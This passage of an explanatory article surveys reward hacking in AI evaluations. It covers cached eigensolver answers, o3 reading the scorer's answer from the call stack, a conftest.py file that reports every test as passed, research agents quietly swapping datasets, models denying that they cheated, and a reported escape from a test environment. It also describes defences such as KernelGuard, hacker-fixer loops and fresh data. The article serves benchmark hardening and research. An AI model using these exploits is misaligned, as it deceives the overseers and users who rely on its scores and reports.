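The search also found exploits. For about the first third of the run, the best programs for one task timed several versions of themselves on first use and kept the fastest. Engineers often do this in ordinary software, where the user waits for the trial runs only once. In a benchmark, the trial runs happen during the warm-up, which isn't timed. Qu and colleagues classed this as reward hacking and banned it. Replacing the trial runs with a fixed table lowered that program's speedup from 25.4 to 23.9, but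 the search soon regained the lost speedup.

They also found a fault in their own scorer, which for a time counted a program as correct even if it had run on fewer inputs than it should have. After they fixed this, some of their best results got worse.

Stricter checks don't always make the final program slower. On another task, the fastest early program was 5.7 times as fast as the baseline and passed the official tests, but its rounding errors grew too large on bigger inputs. The repaired version was only 4.2 times as fast as the baseline, but the search then built on that version and produced a program 15.2 times as fast.

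Half of the system's programs are longer than about 7,000 lines, and agents write them faster than people can review them. Qu and colleagues run 12 checks before counting an entry, including tests on extra shapes and extreme values. They looked for a way to prove the programs correct instead, but the best tool they found covered only about 16% of the tasks. Their largest speedup is 1,062-fold, on a single-operation task. The benchmark's site accepted it, but a result so far above the median of 3.8 deserves the same kind of inspection main_horse gave Sakana's.

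### The eigensolver that looked up its answers

GPU MODE, an online community of GPU programmers, runs contests with public rankings. In one 2026 contest, contestants had to compute eigendecompositions for batches of symmetric matrices on a B200 GPU. An eigendecomposition finds the directions that a matrix only stretches or flips, and the factor by which it scales each one. The ranking used the geometric mean across 13 workloads.

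A contestant with the username msuiche took first place with a time of 1.2 milliseconds, while the second-place time was 7.1. The program came from an AI agent called Twinkle. According to Twinkle's own account, *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, the harness called each submission once to check its answers, then timed it on matrices with the same contents. The submission solved each matrix during the untimed check and saved the solution. During timing, it identified the matrix from its shape and 256 of its entries and looked up the solution.

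The solutions were correct, so they passed the checker. The harness had given the submission fresh copies of the matrices and cleared the processor's cache, but neither step erases solutions that a program has stored and looks up by the matrices' contents. SOL-ExecBench's shifting addresses wouldn't have stopped this either. Its only defence that checks for caching by content is the language model that reads the code.

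A check against the hardware limit would probably have missed it too. The central workloads have 640 matrices of size 512 × 512. Reading them and writing an equal amount of output takes at least 0.17 milliseconds on a B200, so data movement doesn't rule out a time of about 1.2 milliseconds. A limit based on arithmetic is hard to set because the amount of work depends on the values in the matrices. Twinkle's honest solver took 107 milliseconds on ordinary matrices of this size but 8.4 milliseconds on matrices whose stretch factors were all close to 1 or −1.

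The contest was for solving new matrices, though Twinkle points out that saving solutions would be sensible in a service that often gets the same matrix twice. The shortcut was also unsafe in general, because two matrices can agree in 256 entries and differ elsewhere, and the program would then return the solution to the wrong one.

A harness can prevent caching by giving the submission a new matrix in every timed call. Keeping the matrices secret isn't enough if the harness repeats them, because the submission can save the solution during the first timed call and reuse it in later ones. A first call that takes much longer than the rest is a warning sign that is easy to check.

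By July 13 the entry was gone from the ranking, and the leading entry ran in 6.6 milliseconds. Twinkle's best legitimate solver took 29.9 milliseconds, which would have put it just outside the top twenty.

In another 2026 GPU MODE contest, on groups of matrix products, a submission ran a single GPU kernel where the harness counted several calls. One of the contest's workloads splits into 120 pieces, which leaves 28 of the B200's 148 processing units idle. Pooling the work of several calls could keep those units busy, but a user who needs each answer before making the next call couldn't pool them.

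### KernelGuard

Fixing exploits one at a time is too slow for a contest that receives thousands of entries a day. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues present a system that screened submissions to three live contests for AMD processors. It applies fixed rules written by experts and a cautious version of the hardware time limit, and it uses a language model to investigate submissions with tools. When the model reports a new exploit with high confidence, the finding becomes another fixed rule, which takes almost no compute to run.

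Before the system was in place, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacks. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were, compared with about 1,400 expected at the earlier rate.

The drop is encouraging but may overstate the improvement. The counts include only detected hacks, and the contests' evaluation code is public, so some contestants may have switched to tricks nobody has noticed. The figures also count submissions rather than people. A few agents that submitted the same exploit hundreds of times could account for much of the earlier total, and if those agents left, that alone would have lowered the rate.

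### Language models that attack and repair a harness

Developers can have a model look for exploits before contestants find them. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first measured how common exploits are. They told three leading models to pass the tests for 1,968 command-line agent tasks without doing the tasks. The models couldn't see the tests, but they succeeded on 323 tasks (16%).

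One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. An agent replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that prints the three expected answers. Because Zhong and colleagues asked the agents to cheat, the 16% measures how many tasks a model can cheat on, not how often models cheat unprompted.

One proposed remedy is a loop with three roles. A "hacker" model looks for an exploit, a "fixer" model changes the harness to block it, and a "solver" then attempts the task without exploits to check that the harness still accepts real solutions. The hacker can read the harness's code, and each fix applies to every task that uses the same harness.

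Reading the code helped the hacker find less obvious exploits. Since a speedup is a ratio of two times, a program can also score well by slowing down the reference. In one run, the hacker's program made the reference do useless matrix multiplications before each timed call, which produced a speedup of 93,862. None of 49 attempts by models that couldn't see the code used this idea.

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on KernelBench's single-operation tasks for about a day, with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. They then tested the harness on programs by two stronger models. The models wrote some of these programs with descriptions of exploits from public reports, but for the rest they had to devise their own exploits or solve the task honestly.

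| Programs accepted | Original harness | After the loop | After the loop, with two defences relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Known exploits, Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Own exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Own exploits, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| Honest programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 0% | 98% |
| Honest programs, Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 0% | 92% |

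The middle column shows what can happen without a proper solver. To save computation, Zhong and colleagues used the reference solution instead. The reference doesn't use PyTorch's standard method of loading custom CUDA code, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that method along with the exploits. The final harness rejected every honest program until the researchers had the fixer relax two defences.

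Relaxing defences can also let blocked exploits through again. When Zhong and colleagues made the same change to the fifth-round harness, the share of Gemini's own exploits that passed rose from 0% to 61%. By the eighth round, other defences compensated for the change.

The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. The attacking models wrote their programs once, and Zhong and colleagues scored the same programs against each version of the harness, so the attackers could not respond to the new defences. The hacker in the loop could respond, and it was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. An exploit also counted as a success only if the harness reported at least a 12-fold speedup, so a program that faked a threefold speedup would have counted as a failure.

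The loop worked less well on 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, which are more varied. The success rate of known exploits fell from 50% to 39%, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro's own exploits from 39% to 17%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. Some tasks could not be fixed by changing the tests. For example, one requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the benchmark's sandbox the result looks the same as just deleting the file.

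### Exploits during reinforcement learning

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained GPT-5 to write programs in Triton, a language for GPU kernels, and found six kinds of reward hacking. All six concern who does the work rather than how long it takes:

- The program calls PyTorch's own operation.
- It calls PyTorch's operation and passes the result through a GPU kernel that only copies it.
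- Its GPU kernel adds zero or multiplies by one.
- Its GPU kernel computes something that the program then ignores.
- Its GPU kernel sits behind a condition that is never met.
- It defines a GPU kernel and never uses it.

The reward may explain this pattern. If $s$ is the speedup over code from PyTorch's compiler, a correct program earns

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-0.8)}}.$$

The reward is 0.55 for a program that runs as fast as the compiler's code, 0.90 for a threefold speedup and almost exactly 1 for anything above tenfold. Faking a 100-fold speedup therefore gains very little over faking a fivefold one. But a program that hands the work to PyTorch may run about as fast as the compiler's code and earn roughly half the maximum reward, while an honest attempt with a bug earns nothing.

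Tehrani and colleagues first check automatically that the program refers to at least one GPU kernel, directly or through other functions. This catches the first and last kinds on the list. In the other four, the code mentions a GPU kernel, so GPT-5 has to judge whether the kernel contributes anything. GPT-5 is also the model they were training, so it may fail to recognize a trick for the same reasons the trained model came up with it.

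The team behind Kevin-32B, another model trained to write GPU kernels, gave no reward to programs that used PyTorch's functions, as Qu and colleagues note. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) credits the same team with showing that programs can pick up the reference's answer from reused memory, the fault behind Sakana's 150-fold speedup. The paper's own harness keeps the reference's output in memory until the comparison is over, so no candidate can be given that block of memory. This closes the main route, but a candidate could still pick up a copy of the answer left over from an intermediate step.

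### False alarms

A detector that rejects honest work can also distort a search by steering it away from whatever triggers the detector. *KernelGuard*'s figures don't show how many honest contestants it rejected. METR has a public challenge in which people write a fast program to compute running totals and Claude judges whether they cheated. In *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, a programmer who spent a few hours on the challenge with Claude's help reports that the judge flagged legitimate optimizations.

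Even people find it hard to decide what counts as an exploit. On one SOL-ExecBench task, Qu and colleagues' program fell back on an existing library and passed every automatic check. They rejected it in code review because it was not their own work. The replacement runs at less than a third of the baseline's speed, so a user would be better off with the rejected program.

### Timing a GPU kernel inside a larger program

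Most of these exploits depend on the harness repeatedly running one operation in isolation. In a real training run, the inputs and the model's weights change at every step, so saved results are useless. Work on a second stream has to finish before the next operation can use the result, so its running time counts toward the total.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, measured reward hacking in agents that wrote GPU kernels for KernelBench tasks. The agents were given only the speedup of each operation on its own. The researchers then put the kernels into training runs of three kinds of network, including the language model GPT-2, and measured how much of the speedup remained. By this test, the original agent had hacked the reward in 55% of 38 cases, compared with 32% for a later version that the system had produced by repeatedly rewriting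 the agent's code and 39% for a version designed by people.

Those rates correspond to about 21, 12 and 15 of the 38 cases, so the order of the last two could easily be chance. The definition of reward hacking is also broad, because a speedup can disappear in a training run either when the program cheated or when an honest programmer tuned it for conditions that don't occur there. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* makes a similar comparison across thousands of searches by three models.

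Whole-program timing can make real improvements hard to see. If an operation takes 5% of a training step, doubling its speed shortens the step by only 2.5%, and ordinary variation between runs can hide a difference that small. Whole-program timing also doesn't catch every exploit in SOL-ExecBench's list. Neural networks often train well with 16-bit numbers, so a program that quietly lowers the precision would keep its speedup.

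## Data leakage and evaluation bugs in machine-learning research

Most machine-learning results have no standard comparable to the reference implementation a GPU kernel must match or the statement a formal proof must establish. The specification is accuracy on future cases, which a harness can't measure directly, so researchers train a model on some examples and estimate that accuracy from a test set of others. The estimate can be much too high even if nobody cheated.

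### How a wrong result passes its own evaluation

Researchers usually divide their data into a training set to fit the model, a validation set to choose among versions, and a test set to measure the final version once. Data leakage occurs when a flaw in how they collect, divide or prepare the data gives the model information it would not have in real use. In the simplest case, test examples also appear in the training set. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70%, but it has memorized 200 of the 1,000 test examples. It gets those 200 right and about 560 of the other 800, so its measured accuracy is about 76%.

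Researchers can also spoil a test set without training on it, by using it to make choices. Suppose a team has 100 models that are all exactly 80% accurate and make their mistakes independently. The team tests each one on the same 100 examples. The standard deviation of a score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}}=0.04,$$

or four percentage points. Some models will be lucky, and the best of the 100 will score about 89% on average. If the team publishes that model with its score, the reported accuracy is about nine points too high, although every calculation is correct. On a new test set the same model would score about 80%.

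With 10,000 test examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.4 points and the best score falls to about 81%. Real models also tend to make the same mistakes, which further reduces the effect. But a team that keeps adjusting its models based on their test scores is effectively trying many more models than it reports.

The scoring code can also be wrong. For example, a script might skip any test case that crashes the program being scored. A program that crashes on 400 of 1,000 cases and gets 540 of the other 600 right would then score 90% instead of 54%.

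### Leakage in published science

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews in which researchers had looked for errors in their own fields. All 22 reported leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers across 17 fields.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of data leakage. Four break the separation between training and test data, for example when researchers choose the model's inputs by checking which ones work best on the whole dataset. In the fifth, the inputs give away the answer, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. In the other three, the test set doesn't represent the cases the claim is about. A study of tissue images claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but the same patients appeared in its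 training and test sets. An autism study left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalyzed four papers on predicting civil wars, published in leading political science journals. The papers had reported that complex machine-learning models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. If this procedure uses data on which countries had a war, the filled-in values can contain information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Two more papers reused that dataset, and the fourth used inputs that were close substitutes for the outcome. After they corrected these errors, Kapoor and Narayanan found that the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression.

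By May 2024, Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The list counts known cases, so it does not give an error rate, and its total depends heavily on where people have looked. A single review of legal research examined 171 papers and contributed 156 of them to the list. A follow-up post, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, suggests that the total is a vast underestimate. That is plausible, since most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, and reading the four civil-war papers would not have revealed any of their errors.

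### AI systems that run whole experiments

AI systems that do research on their own can make similar mistakes. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan experiments, run them and write papers. The task was to decide whether a sequence of colored shapes satisfies a hidden rule. Luo and colleagues invented this task so that no language model could have seen the data before.

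The researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels to check whether the systems were using them. Even a program that knew the rule perfectly would get the flipped examples wrong, so a system that didn't use the test labels should score no higher than about 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of 20 runs.

In those four runs, The AI Scientist v2 replaced the supplied dataset with a subset or with data it generated itself, and its papers did not always disclose this. The systems had not looked at the test answers. The near-perfect scores probably came from generated data, because a subset would normally contain flipped labels too. Agent Laboratory used an undisclosed subset once and synthetic data once, but its scores never exceeded the limit by more than one point.

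Both systems selected results by their test scores. Each has a step that chooses the most promising of several candidate studies. Luo and colleagues gave this step five candidates, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. A system that ignored the test set would have made the same choices with either set of scores.

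| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best training and validation results | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst training and validation results | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The reversed candidates are artificial. A careful researcher would suspect a bug in a model that did badly in training but very well on the test, yet the AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate about half the time.

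Luo and colleagues also asked a language model to detect four kinds of error in such projects, some of which they had planted. Given only the finished paper, the model was 51% accurate, about the same as chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was 74% accurate but still raised false alarms on 30% of the sound projects. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code for AI-generated research.

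### Research agents that look for the answer

In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described models that deliberately bypassed the evaluation. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. METR suggests this may be because the agent could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, but the tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different.

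One task was to write a fast GPU kernel for running totals. The scorer computed the correct answer before calling o3's function. The function searched the call stack (the chain of functions then running, with their variables) for that answer and returned it. It also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the GPU. In Sakana's case, a program picked up a correct answer that happened to be left in memory. Here, o3 wrote in the code comments that its function would return the scorer's answer if it could find it and run a real GPU kernel otherwise.

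In another run, o3 returned an object that counted as equal to anything, so the comparison with the correct answer always succeeded. In a third, it replaced the scoring function for a programming contest with one that reported success every time.

The task on which o3 cheated most often was to speed up a script that trains a language model. The trained weights had to stay close to a set of reference weights. Copying the reference weights meets this condition perfectly without any training. A harness could prevent this by running the script on new data at scoring time and keeping the matching reference weights inaccessible to the agent.

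METR tried adding instructions to this task, with 20 runs for each version. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results. Without an added instruction, o3 planned to cheat in its first response in 80% of runs. The rate stayed at 80% when the prompt asked it not to cheat, and rose to 95% when the prompt asked it to use only the methods the designer intended. The rate was 70% when the prompt asked it not to reward hack, and also when the prompt said that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. The difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs and could easily be chance.

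A software engineer later reproduced the main result independently. A language-model judge classed all ten of o3's attempts at the training-speed task as cheating, and telling o3 not to copy the reference weights did not help. A further warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification reduced the count to three in ten. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance, although the engineer had checked the judge on only a few examples. Rewriting the task as a casual request from a colleague brought the cheating back.

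Misunderstanding does not explain all of this behavior. After o3 planned one of these exploits, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. METR also paid people to attempt the same tasks, with a bonus for high scores. They almost never cheated in these ways, and METR knew of one case, though people also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

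METR looked for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. In a set of runs by an older Claude model, inspecting scores found three cases and reading transcripts found four, with two cases in common. If the two methods miss cases independently, the standard estimate of the total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, so both methods missed about one case. The sample is tiny, but either method alone would probably have missed a substantial share.

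### How often models cheat on evaluations

In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched its old evaluation records for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who describe the results, separate solution contamination, where a model finds the answer, from grader gaming, where it exploits the scoring. CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% of records for Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and a total of about 0.3% for SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real bugs in Python projects. The rate was 4.8% on an internal set of tasks about known software vulnerabilities, and all three figures are lower bounds.

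NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes how models cheated. OpenAI's o3 downloaded a later version of a project to see how its developers had fixed the bug. OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to repair code that failed an internal check, but it removed the check. GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server through a particular vulnerability, but it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. For example, every model in one comparison tried to guess the secret string that solves a Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded.

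NIST's *Background* describes two other ways to measure the problem. Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, and models' performance fell by about 15%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, where passing is a sign of cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

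*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) later found a much higher rate of cheating on cybersecurity tasks than NIST had. It audited 22 models and found that 37.1% of their passes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so about 15% of all runs were false accepts, roughly 50 times NIST's 0.3%, which is also a share of all runs. The models were mostly newer than NIST's, and Kouremetis had each run audited individually. A strict warning that listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure lowered the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned.

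The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts attempts to cheat as well as successes. In its cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked, so reading a model's transcript is a more reliable check than asking the model.

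In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The results for six of the models are as follows.

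| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance. The order of the best models is less certain, because a model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios gains four percentage points from that scenario alone. Gray Swan's definition is broader than METR's. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using, which harmed its users' interests but did not get a wrong answer past a checker.

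A low cheating rate on ordinary tasks does not rule out serious cases. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article on Gray Swan's results, reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

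### Agent benchmarks that need no solutions

These rates depend on the harness as well as the model. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, a system that has a coding agent search a benchmark for flaws and write an exploit using only the information and actions a model would have during a normal evaluation. Its exploits got nearly perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in all.

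The exploit for SWE-bench Verified is nine lines long. The harness runs a project's tests in the same container as the agent's code and accepts the results without checking them. It restores the original test files before running the tests but leaves any new files in place. The testing program automatically loads a file called `conftest.py`, so an agent can add one that changes every result to "passed". On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, the main flaws were that agents could access the reference answers and that the scoring logic had gaps.

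BenchJack shows what a determined agent could do rather than what models usually do, but real scores have been wrong for similar reasons. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fix from the project's history.

Wang and colleagues then had a second agent patch each benchmark. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack searched again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. Repeated rounds of searching and patching, similar to the hacker-fixer loop for KernelBench, brought that share below 10% in those four. By the end, BenchJack found no exploits in two of them, though some may remain. Most of the other benchmarks had a basic design fault that a patch could not remove, such as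 running the agent and the scorer in the same environment.

### Contamination in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 for different reasons, explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of these (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need, such as a particular function name. In 26, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention.

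These tests mostly reject correct answers rather than accept wrong ones. Wang and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that wrong solutions could pass, but OpenAI did not report that. False rejections do make leaked answers more useful, however. If a model that had not seen the answers could solve none of the 82 tasks, its score could not exceed 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so further gains would increasingly have depended on having seen the answers.

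Some models had already seen some of the coding tasks they were tested on, which come from public projects whose code is common in training data. In one task, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the description never mentioned. GPT-5.2 added it after recalling, in its reasoning, roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one of the official fixes word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another fix when given little more than the task's identifier. These results show that the models remembered some tasks, but they don't measure how much this raised the models' scores.

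OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found less contamination. BenchJack's exploits also worked on SWE-bench Pro, so a benchmark with less contamination can still have an insecure harness.

### Fresh data as a check

There are good reasons to treat leakage separately from loopholes in a checker. Most leakage is accidental, and the political scientists who filled in their missing values were not looking for a way past an evaluation. Machine-learning research also has no counterpart to a proof kernel that could confirm the final result. But a claim about accuracy extends to cases nobody has used yet, so other researchers can test it by collecting new ones. They cannot test a misstated theorem this way, because rechecking a valid proof always gives the same verdict and no new observation can contradict the theorem.

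But both problems can result from search pressure. Picking the luckiest of 100 models produces a false result in the same way as picking the fastest of 1,000 GPU kernels. Fresh data also exposes only errors that do not recur in it. New patient records will still list blood-pressure drugs. O3's function for running totals gives the right answer on any new input, as long as the scorer has already computed that answer, and the nine-line exploit also works on new bugs. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking in programming tasks, found that held-out tests caught very little that a language-model judge had missed. Detecting these faults requires a different harness or a different way of collecting data.

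Fresh data can also be scarce. Few civil wars begin in any year, so a new test of those predictions could take a long time. A test set also loses its value once people use it to choose among models, while a corrected theorem statement stays correct however many provers attempt it.

A test set can stay useful for longer if its developers keep it secret, as Gray Swan does with its test items, but outsiders then can't check it for mistakes.
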